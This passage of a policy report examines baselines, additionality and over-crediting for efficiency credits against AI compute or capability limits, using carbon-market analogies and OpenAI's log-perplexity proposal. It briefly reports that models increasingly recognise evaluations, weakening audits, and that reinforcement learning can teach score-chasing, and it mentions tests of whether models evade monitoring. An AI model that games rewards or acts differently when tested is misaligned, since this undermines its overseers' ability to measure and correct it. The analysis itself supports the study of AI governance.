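# Baselines and additionality for crediting efficiency gains against AI compute or capability limits

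## What an efficiency credit is and why it needs a baseline

Large AI models take enormous amounts of computing to build and run, and a number of researchers, politicians and company leaders want to limit either the computing or the capability it produces. Suppose a developer under such a limit learns to train a model with half the computing it used to need. A regulator could reward the developer with extra room under the limit, called an efficiency credit. To decide how much to give, the regulator needs a baseline, which is the level of computing use from which it measures the saving. It also has to ask whether the saving is additional, meaning that the developer would not have made it without the prospect of a credit. Baselines and additionality both come from environmental policy, above all from carbon markets.

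### Computing, and three ways to limit it

The usual unit of AI computing is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed.

Developers use operations in two phases. In training, they run large amounts of data through a model and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. In inference, the finished model answers users. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ FLOP. They estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly a trillionth as much, for a prompt and answer totaling 750 tokens (word fragments). But they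 also put OpenAI's volume at about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and at that rate a year of inference takes about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not far short of the training run.

A developer can train a model less, let it work longer on each answer, and end up with an equally capable system. A credit based only on training compute would reward this even though the developer may have saved nothing overall. There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on general data, and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. If the baseline included these and the developer's later figure did not, the difference would look like an efficiency gain.

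Regulators care about operations mainly as a proxy for capability. More training compute lowers a model's prediction errors fairly smoothly and also improves its practical abilities, though less predictably. A limit can also target capability directly. For example, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes common limits based on how well models predict text or code.

A limit on computing can take three forms, two of which are a threshold and a cap. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold: a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but may carry on. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development in the meantime. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an article hostile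 to the bill, puts the line for the pause at the same 10²⁵ operations. This line would be a cap, because nobody could train or modify a system above it until a new federal department had issued safety rules.

The third form is a budget, a total that a regulator can divide among developers. Christoph proposes one in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would fix the total computing available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would hold tradable permits for their shares. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of computing, which gives them extra room under the budget. An efficiency credit would give developers extra room for using computing more efficiently.

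The effect of a credit depends on whether it applies to a threshold, a cap or a budget. A credit against a threshold would let a developer avoid some duties. A credit against a cap would let a developer train a larger model than its rivals are allowed to. A credit added to a budget would raise the total that the regulator had fixed, unless someone else gave up an equal amount.

### Better chips and better methods

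Bornstein and Bedi cite company figures of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours for one chatbot query. At 0.3 watt-hours, a query uses enough electricity to light a 10-watt bulb for just under two minutes. A chip that uses half as much electricity per operation would halve the query's energy use, but the query would still take the same number of operations. This kind of improvement is a gain in hardware efficiency, meaning more operations for each unit of energy or money.

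Alternatively, the old chip could run a model that has half as many parameters and answers equally well. The query would then take roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP instead of 8 × 10¹⁴, and electricity use would fall along with the number of operations. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means more performance per operation.

The unit of the limit therefore determines which gains can count. If a regulator limits FLOP, the better chip frees no room under the limit, because the developer performs as many operations as before. If it limits electricity, both improvements free some room. A headline figure may not show which kind of gain produced it. For example, Bornstein and Bedi note that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. But emissions depend on the chips, the model and the power supply.

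Bornstein and Bedi's main example of an algorithmic gain comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which designed its models to use only part of the network for each token and compressed some of the data the models hold in memory. Bornstein and Bedi report that the models performed on a par with the leading models of the time at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek achieved this with no efficiency credit on offer. They think US restrictions on chip exports pushed Chinese developers in this direction, which seems plausible.

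Algorithmic gains are large enough to undermine any limit that counts operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms for language models were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. That estimate is old for this field. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a more recent remark by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Writing in a personal capacity, the staff member said that much of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from gains in compute efficiency rather than from more compute. This is an informed impression without a figure, but it also suggests that efficiency gains are large.

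### Allowances and credits

Environmental regulators have two designs for trading, and the difference between them explains why the baseline carries so much weight.

In cap-and-trade, the regulator caps total use and issues a matching number of allowances, each permitting one unit of use. Companies may buy, sell and often save allowances, but they can't create new ones. Say a regulator issues 200 allowances for computing, 100 to each of two developers. The first needs only 70 and sells 30 to the second, which uses 130. Total use is still 200, the cap the regulator set. Christoph's permits follow this design, as does Bornstein and Bedi's proposal for an annual power budget for inference.

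In baseline-and-credit, which Bornstein and Bedi call a credit program, the regulator gives each company a baseline and issues nothing at the start. A company that stays below its baseline receives credits for the difference, which it can sell to a company that exceeds its own. If the two developers each have a baseline of 100, they can end up at 70 and 130, as before, with the first selling 30 credits to the second.

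The two designs give different results when circumstances change or the regulator makes a mistake. Suppose a third developer enters the market. Under cap-and-trade, it must get its allowances from the existing 200. Under baseline-and-credit, it gets a baseline of 100 like the others, and permitted use across the three rises to 300. Bornstein and Bedi make the same point about pollution, noting that total emissions can rise in a growing economy even though every company has a baseline.

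Suppose instead that the regulator thinks the first developer needs 130 units when it needs 70. If the regulator has 200 allowances to hand out, it gives that developer 130 and the second developer 70. This is unfair to the second developer, which has to buy what it lacks, but total use still cannot exceed 200. Under baseline-and-credit, a baseline of 130 earns the first developer 60 credits when it should have earned 30. The second developer buys them all and uses 160 units, so total use reaches 230. The extra 30 units result entirely from the regulator's mistake in setting the baseline. Granting more credits than real reductions justify is called over-crediting.

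Cap-and-trade can also fail, because a regulator can set the total too high. Christoph recalls that this happened in the early years of the EU's carbon market, when regulators handed out too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and he says the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. A regulator can fix a loose cap by lowering a single public number, whereas errors in baselines are spread over every company that has one, and each company has a reason to argue for a generous figure.

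An efficiency credit against a compute limit brings the second design into the first. The regulator has a total, and it agrees to enlarge that total whenever a developer beats its baseline. (A tax credit for efficient data centres is something else, because it pays in money and leaves the limit alone.)

### What is law and what is only proposed

As of early December 2026, no AI law in force appears to give a developer extra room under a compute or capability limit in return for greater efficiency. How to measure such a credit is still a design question.

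Existing laws use amounts of computing as triggers, including the EU's threshold and a US export rule of November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will supply companies from China and certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit is based on the power of the chips, so using them more efficiently does not allow a customer more of it. Two earlier American triggers are not in force because President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that contained one, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the 2024 state bill that contained the other.

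The stricter limits are all proposals. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes a pause on advanced development, a permanent prohibition on superintelligence, and penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and Heffernan notes that neither chamber has held a hearing or a vote on it.

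The companies' own proposals are more recent. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, to be loosened as safeguards improve. The same day, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to train its successors, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Neither proposal would give developers credit for efficiency gains. OpenAI's limits would loosen in return for better safeguards, and the length of Amodei's delay would not depend on the developer's efficiency.

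The American proposal closest to a reward for efficiency concerns tax. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) wants data centres to meet high standards of efficiency and sustainability to keep benefits such as bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment early. Warner has put the idea into a bill, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among those likely to gain from the Democrats' new majorities. The bill would give an efficient data centre money but no additional computing. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters have given Congress a mandate to act on AI, but are unsure what form this will take.

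### From 100 units to 10

The following chapters use the same example for every baseline. In year 0, a certain training task needs 100 arbitrary units of compute. Better methods then make the whole field three times as efficient each year, so a typical developer needs about 33 units in year 1 and about 11 in year 2. By year 2, one developer can do the task with 10.

That developer's use has fallen by 90 units. How many of those units deserve credit depends on which of four kinds of baseline the regulator chooses.

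| Baseline | What the regulator compares the 10 units with | Baseline in year 2 | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed base year | What the task needed in year 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Counterfactual scenario | What this developer would have used if no credit had existed; suppose 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Peer benchmark | What other developers typically need in the same year | about 11.1 | about 1.1 |
| Trend projection | Past progress, extended forward; suppose 2.5 times a year | 16 | 6 |

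The developer is the same in every row. At its current efficiency, it could do nine more training runs of the same kind with a credit of 90 units, but only about a ninth of one with a credit of 1.1. The difference between the two credits is the progress of the field as a whole, which brought the typical developer from 100 units down to 11.

Two of the rows also depend on disputable judgements. The 12 units in the counterfactual row are an assumption about what would have happened without the scheme. If the developer had been heading for 10 units anyway, its credit would be zero. In the last row, the regulator used the older estimate of 2.5 times a year, while the field in the example moved at 3 times a year. The correct rate would have given a projection of 11.1 units and a credit of 1.1, so a modest error in the rate, over only two years, makes the credit more than five times too large.

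## Whether an efficiency gain should earn credit or use up the budget

Using any of the four baselines assumes that the developer's 90-unit saving deserves some credit. That assumption is wrong if the regulator limits compute because it is worried about what AI models can do. A developer that becomes more efficient should then be allowed less compute than before.

### The argument for credit

The argument for credit comes from environmental policy. If a regulator limits computing to reduce a harm that grows with the amount of computing, an efficient developer uses less computing, causes less harm, and so deserves a reward. Whether this argument works depends on which harm the regulator wants to reduce.

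If the aim is to save electricity, an efficiency gain helps as long as the developer doesn't fill the freed capacity with other work. Doing the same work with a third of the operations, on the same chips, uses roughly a third of the electricity. But an efficiency credit is permission to compute, so the developer uses electricity again when it redeems the credit. Rewarding the gain with cash instead would avoid this.

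A regulator might instead want to limit total computing, because computing is easy to count. Christoph points out that cloud providers already track it by the hour for each chip, whereas judging a model's capabilities is partly subjective. With this aim, the second premise is true by definition, but a credit raises the total the regulator wanted to limit. Christoph also concedes that computing is not itself the harm.

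Regulators usually worry about dangerous capability, and for that harm the second premise fails. A model is dangerous because of what it can do, which depends on both the number of operations and how well the developer uses them. If better methods let a developer build the same model with a third of the operations, the model is just as dangerous, and if the developer uses as many operations as before, it gets a more dangerous model.

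Recent figures suggest that the number of training operations is a poor guide to a model's capability. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report of December 2026. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general-purpose models only above 10²⁶ operations, according to Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. That requirement would not have covered most of this leading developer's 2026 models.

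### A cap of 100 units

Suppose a regulator caps a developer at 100 units of operations a year, and better algorithms then make each operation worth three of the old ones. The developer's effective compute is its number of operations multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date.

If the regulator ignores the gain, the developer may still perform 100 units of operations, which now accomplish as much as 300 did last year. If the regulator credits the gain, it calculates that last year's work now takes only 33.3 units and adds the 66.7 units saved to the cap. The developer may then perform 166.7 units, equivalent to 500 at last year's efficiency. If the regulator instead counts the gain against the budget by capping effective compute at 100, the developer may perform only 33.3 units. The table also gives figures for a second year of threefold progress, with the saving still measured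 from the original 100 units.

| Rule | Operations allowed after a threefold gain | Effective compute | Operations allowed after a ninefold gain | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on operations, no credit | 100 | 300 | 100 | 900 |
| Cap on operations, plus credit | 166.7 | 500 | 188.9 | 1,700 |
| Cap on effective compute | 33.3 | 100 | 11.1 | 100 |

With a cap of C operations and an efficiency gain of g, work that used the whole cap now takes C/g operations, a saving of C(1 − 1/g). Adding that saving to the cap allows C(2 − 1/g) operations. Multiplying by g gives effective compute of (2g − 1)C, compared with gC without the credit.

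On the same chips, the credit also lets electricity use rise two-thirds above the level the regulator chose, even though the regulator's aim may have been to save electricity.

For capability, the credit is the smaller part of the problem. It can never quite double the permitted operations, because a developer can't save more than the 100 units it started with, whereas the efficiency gain can keep growing. Capability also rises more slowly than effective compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing needed for the last one. If that multiple is ten, the efficiency gain that raises effective compute from 100 to 300 is worth about 0.48 of a step, and the credit that raises it from 300 to 500 adds about 0.22. The uncounted gain therefore matters roughly twice as much as the credit in the first year,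 and the difference grows in later years. Refusing credit is not enough to limit capability. A regulator also has to lower the cap on operations as methods improve, or measure capability directly.

### Unused allowances are already a reward

Under a fixed cap, a developer that becomes more efficient benefits without any credit. The previous chapter's two developers have 100 allowances each. If the first becomes three times as efficient, it can sell 66.7 of its allowances, or keep them and train a better model. Total use is at most 200 in either case.

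If the regulator also issues 66.7 credits for the saving, the first developer is rewarded twice for one gain. It has 133.3 units to sell, and total use can reach 266.7. The regulator could cancel the unused allowances before issuing the credits, but the credits would then only replace those allowances.

Another advantage of the fixed cap is that nobody needs to determine whether the developer would have become more efficient anyway, because the total is 200 either way. Additionality matters when credits enlarge the budget, for example because they come from a developer outside the cap. Suppose the first developer has no cap, cuts its use from 100 to 33.3, and sells 66.7 credits to the second, which has a cap of 100 and now uses 166.7. Together they use 200. If the prospect of selling credits caused the cut, they would also have used 200 without the scheme, so the credits did not increase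 total use. If the first developer would have made the cut anyway, they would have used 133.3 without the scheme, so the credits added 66.7 units. In carbon markets, credits from outside the cap are called offsets, and Christoph lists questionable offsets among the problems those markets had.

Many cuts in computing may well happen even without credit. Hyperdimensional observes that companies generally want to grow, but computing is a cost, so they want to use less of it for the same result. A legal threshold gives them another reason to use less.

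### Where the savings go

When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use more of it, which economists call rebound. Under a binding cap, rebound is complete, because the developer either uses the freed units for other work or sells them to someone who will. Without a cap, the size of the rebound has to be measured.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of getting more performance for each dollar of computing. The performance effect is that a developer can train a better model with the same spending, and the access effect is that developers with less money can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is close to rebound, since the developer uses its savings to gain capability.

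Their figures are consistent with this. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Yet from 2010 onwards the number of operations in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, so the leading developers did not use their efficiency gains to shrink their training runs.

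This does not measure rebound. Lower costs may have led developers to use more computing, but they may also have wanted much larger models regardless, and the figures can't separate the two effects. The electricity figures have the same limitation. Christoph cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could pass 945 by 2030. Efficiency gains have not brought the total down, but these figures don't show what it would have been without them.

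Rebound should be weaker where better performance has stopped being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits. Software passed 99% accuracy on this task in the early 2000s, so a company selling such software has little reason to spend its savings on a better model. General-purpose models, the ones regulators want to limit, don't seem to be anywhere near this point.

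The access effect matters to a regulator because it extends to developers outside the limit. In the running example, a task that took 100 units in year 0 takes about 11 in year 2. Anyone with 11 units can then do it, including developers in countries that never adopted the limit. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a short critical period between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and the point when many groups with fewer resources can reproduce it. Efficiency gains make this period end sooner. As an early example of methods spreading, Hyperdimensional reported in 2024 that the Canadian company Cohere had released an open model that beat the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

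The best evidence on diffusion between countries concerns China. According to ChinaTalk, the research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese labs make up about half of that lead, or six and a half months, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk adds that following a few months behind also lets Chinese labs reuse efficiency gains that American labs have already proven. But the Institute's estimate covers only distillation, so the contribution of borrowed efficiency methods is unknown.

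Chinese developers have made some important discoveries about efficiency, but ChinaTalk argues that American developers have made far more, because labs with more computing can run more experiments. If that is right, an American scheme that rewarded developers for new efficiency methods would help Chinese developers too, but the regulator would count only the gains made under its own limit.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit log-perplexity

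A regulator that could measure capability directly wouldn't need to know how efficiently a developer had produced it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay dated 22 November 2026.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token. Researchers test it on data they kept out of training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then average these values over the whole test. This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pre-training loss. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would score 0.

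OpenAI's test data is a sample of its own internal code. The table lists the values Pachocki gives and the capabilities he connects with them. The middle column converts each value into the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
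| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The step from fluent conversation to new mathematics took ten percentage points. Pachocki says that nobody could predict which capabilities would appear at which value. He doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.7, except that it will probably be transformative. He also expects that current methods of auditing models will work less well in that range, and that models will notice more often that they are being tested.

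He therefore proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

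### What a log-perplexity limit would miss

The most damaging objection is that much of a model's capability now comes after pre-training. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which developers let a model attempt tasks and reward it for succeeding. This leaves the pre-training loss unchanged. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its essay. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made it central to his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also included Anthropic's own loss curve.

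According to Kaplan's numbers, reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

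The blogger thezvi draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's curve, which barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time must have come from later training and reasoning models. A limit based on log-perplexity would have captured almost none of that progress.

A limit on pre-training could also lead developers to improve their models in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's concerns, that developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Reinforcement learning is risky because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. Kaplan also has some evidence that larger pre-trained models behave better. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated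 misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But he warns that models have also become better at recognising evaluations, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement is real.

Comparing developers is difficult too. Each uses its own test data, and many use their own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model whose tokenizer makes longer tokens gets a worse score than an equally good model with shorter ones. Kaplan says that the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can be compared only in shape (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The problem looks solvable. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, quoted by thezvi, says that Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data with the same tokenizer and got a directly comparable score of 0.819. Suleyman suggests measuring bits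 per byte of text in future, which would remove the dependence on tokens, though developers would still need to agree on shared test data.

Developers might also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, since at some point it would give the correct token a probability of zero. An auditor would catch this, but it could be unclear whether a company is gaming the measure if it switches to predicting several tokens at once or includes training data that happens to worsen the score.

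Overconfidence could also make a more accurate model look weaker. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the better perplexity. For example, suppose one model answers two-way questions with 80% accuracy and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 70%. Its log-perplexity is 0.53. A second model has 85% accuracy but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 99%. Its confident mistakes raise its log-perplexity to 0.70. The second model looks weaker by this measure, so a limit based on it would stop that model later.

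Finally, some of the test data is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where that floor is. OpenAI's essay warns that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A regulator therefore couldn't treat a hundredth of a point as a constant unit of capability, the way it can treat a tonne of carbon dioxide as a constant unit of emissions.

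Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having. They think developers would probably notice blatant gaming, and that ignoring later training makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful. However, they also find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems under the same perplexity limit. If so, this omission is too serious to leave for a later revision. Kaplan's alternative, as IT之家 describes it, combines several checks, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

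### Ceilings and speed limits

If regulators agree on a measure of capability and set a ceiling on it, they have no use for an efficiency credit. A developer that reaches the ceiling with 33.3 units of operations must stop at the same point as one that needs 100. The efficient developer has saved two-thirds of the operations, and regulators need no baseline because they never count operations. The only credit they could offer is permission to exceed the ceiling, which would defeat its purpose. They also don't need to deduct efficiency gains from a budget, since the capability measure already includes the effect of those gains.

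A ceiling on pre-training alone is leakier, because the efficient developer could spend its 66.7 spare units on reinforcement learning.

Even a complete ceiling leaves a problem that Larsen and colleagues call overhang. Developers keep finding better methods while the ceiling holds, but can't fully use them. If methods improved threefold a year for two years, each developer would have an unused ninefold gain. If the regulator then lifted the ceiling, or one company broke it, capability could jump back towards the old trend. The unused methods could also leak or be stolen. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pre-training algorithms. They add that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that a delay can be worthwhile even if faster progress follows it.

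Unlike a ceiling, a limit on pace needs a reference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wants companies to slow capability advances so that safety work can keep up, without halting progress. Pacing is also one of the five principles for legislation in his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which he proposes no values, and block models that passed one without matching improvements in safety.

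The permitted pace would be hard to choose. Suppose a regulator wanted to halve the normal pace and used OpenAI's log-perplexity as its measure. The figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so half the pace of those years would allow almost no improvement in pre-training. During 2026 it fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.76. Half of that pace would allow a further fall of 0.07 a year, which would take OpenAI to 0.69 after one year, inside the range where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities. The regulator would have to decide which period was normal, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing a baseline for a credit.

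### Permits that reward safeguards

The permits that Christoph proposed in February 2026 would instead give developers extra room if they pose less risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and the result would feed into a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs. Christoph gives no numbers, but if the multipliers were 0.8 and 1.5, a developer with strong safeguards would need 40 permits for 50 units of computing, and one with weak safeguards would need 75. He compares this to rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets.

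The number of permits is fixed, but the amount of computing they cover can vary somewhat. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, 100 permits would cover 125 units of computing. This is reasonable if better safeguards make each unit less dangerous. A more efficient algorithm has the opposite effect, because each operation produces more capability. By Christoph's logic, an algorithmic gain should raise the multiplier.

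His outline includes no such adjustment. A developer that became three times as efficient would need a third of the permits for the same model and could sell the rest or train a stronger one. Developers would therefore still benefit from efficiency, even though the multiplier rewards only safeguards. A fixed number of permits would also allow more capability each year.

### What a limit loses if it gives efficiency no reward

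The best reply in favor of credits is that if every efficiency gain shrinks a developer's allowance, developers have less reason to look for gains, and the world uses more electricity and chips than it needs for the same capability. Developers also have more reason to fight the limit. Support is already doubtful. Hindustan Times questions whether OpenAI's rivals, and developers that release their models openly, would accept a shared perplexity cap.

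The worry about waste is weaker than it sounds. Under a cap on operations, efficiency already benefits the developer, who gets more out of each operation. Under a ceiling on capability, it lowers the cost of reaching the ceiling. Even under a cap on effective compute, the developer gets 100 units of effective compute but pays for only 33.3 units of physical compute, which should be enough incentive to keep improving.

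Secrecy is a more serious concern. A regulator that caps effective compute has to find out that a developer has become three times as efficient, but a developer that admits it loses 66.7 units, so it has a reason to hide the gain. One remedy is to adjust every developer's allowance by the industry's average gain. If the average developer has become three times as efficient and another has become four times as efficient, both may perform 33.3 units, which amount to 100 effective units for the first and about 133 for the second. The more efficient developer keeps a modest reward, and reporting its gain honestly barely affects its allowance. But total capability can then exceed the cap by the amount the leaders gain above the average.

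A regulator could also make efficiency credits valid only for research on safety and monitoring. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models has a similar exception for safety work, according to Diario TI. This restriction would keep some reward for efficiency without directly supporting the development of more capable models. Someone would have to check what the developer uses the computing for, and Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could later move reallocated computing back to capability research.

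## How large an efficiency gain is

The examples so far have assumed that a developer became three times as efficient. A regulator has to measure the actual gain before crediting it or deducting it from a budget, and published estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Some of that range is ordinary uncertainty, but researchers have also measured different things.

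### Calculating the gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. A researcher picks a level of performance, finds how many operations the old and new methods each need to reach it, and divides the old method's count by the new method's. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as many operations.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, do this for the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, using figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. In translation tests, a small Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a strong earlier model trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. A larger Transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP roughly matched a group of older models trained with 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold gain. Sanderson and colleagues therefore put the gain at 20- to 50-fold.

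A simple scaling law, the curve that relates computing to performance, shows how one innovation can have several efficiency gains. Excess error is log-perplexity minus the floor it can't fall below. Suppose the old method has an excess error of 1.00 at 10²¹ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in computing cuts it by about 17%. Method A needs a third as many operations as the old method at every level of performance. Method B also needs a third as many to reach an excess error of 1.00, but its curve is steeper, and each tenfold increase in computing cuts its excess error by about 21%.

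| Excess error to reach | Old method needs (FLOP) | Method A needs | Gain from A | Method B needs | Gain from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 3 |
| 0.69 | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 3 | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.5 |
| 0.48 | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 5.3 × 10²³ | 19 |

If the old method needs C FLOP, B's gain is 3 × (C/10²¹)^0.2. The exponent is 1 − 0.08/0.10, because the old method's error falls as compute to the power −0.08 and B's falls as compute to the power −0.10. Below about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is under 1, so B is less efficient than the method it replaces.

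Even "the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP" has two correct values for a method like B, depending on which method uses the 10²⁵ operations. In the table, the old method uses them, and the gain is 19. If B uses them instead, it reaches a lower error, which the old method would need about 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, so the gain is 39.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Methods like B exist. Sanderson and colleagues tested several known improvements on scaled-down versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at two sizes. Some improvements, such as a technique that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, helped at both sizes, and the best combination of these gave a gain of 3.5. Other improvements, which they had classified in advance as dependent on large amounts of computing, made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

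The evidence for the large gains expected at greater scale comes from other people's published results, not from these experiments. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, acknowledges this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and notes that a model of 165 million parameters is small.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each design's results. The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extending the curves to the amounts of computing that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

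Gundlach and colleagues found a second improvement of this kind in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. A rule from 2020 favoured larger models trained on relatively little data. In 2022, researchers showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but differ more for larger ones, so the gain from switching to the newer rule grows with scale, although it stays below tenfold over much of the range that developers use.

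The choice of comparison can matter as much as scale. Mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only part of its network for each token, is an example. Sanderson and colleagues get a gain of about 11 by comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1, but these models ran on different chips and differed in many other ways. The researchers put more trust in a comparison with equal operations per token, which gives about 7. They also cite a DeepSeek model that matched one of Meta's with 40% of the computing, a gain of 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues take 2 from the literature. On a task that used to need 100 units of computing, these four gains would earn credits of 91, 86, 60 and 50 units.

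### A decade of better training methods

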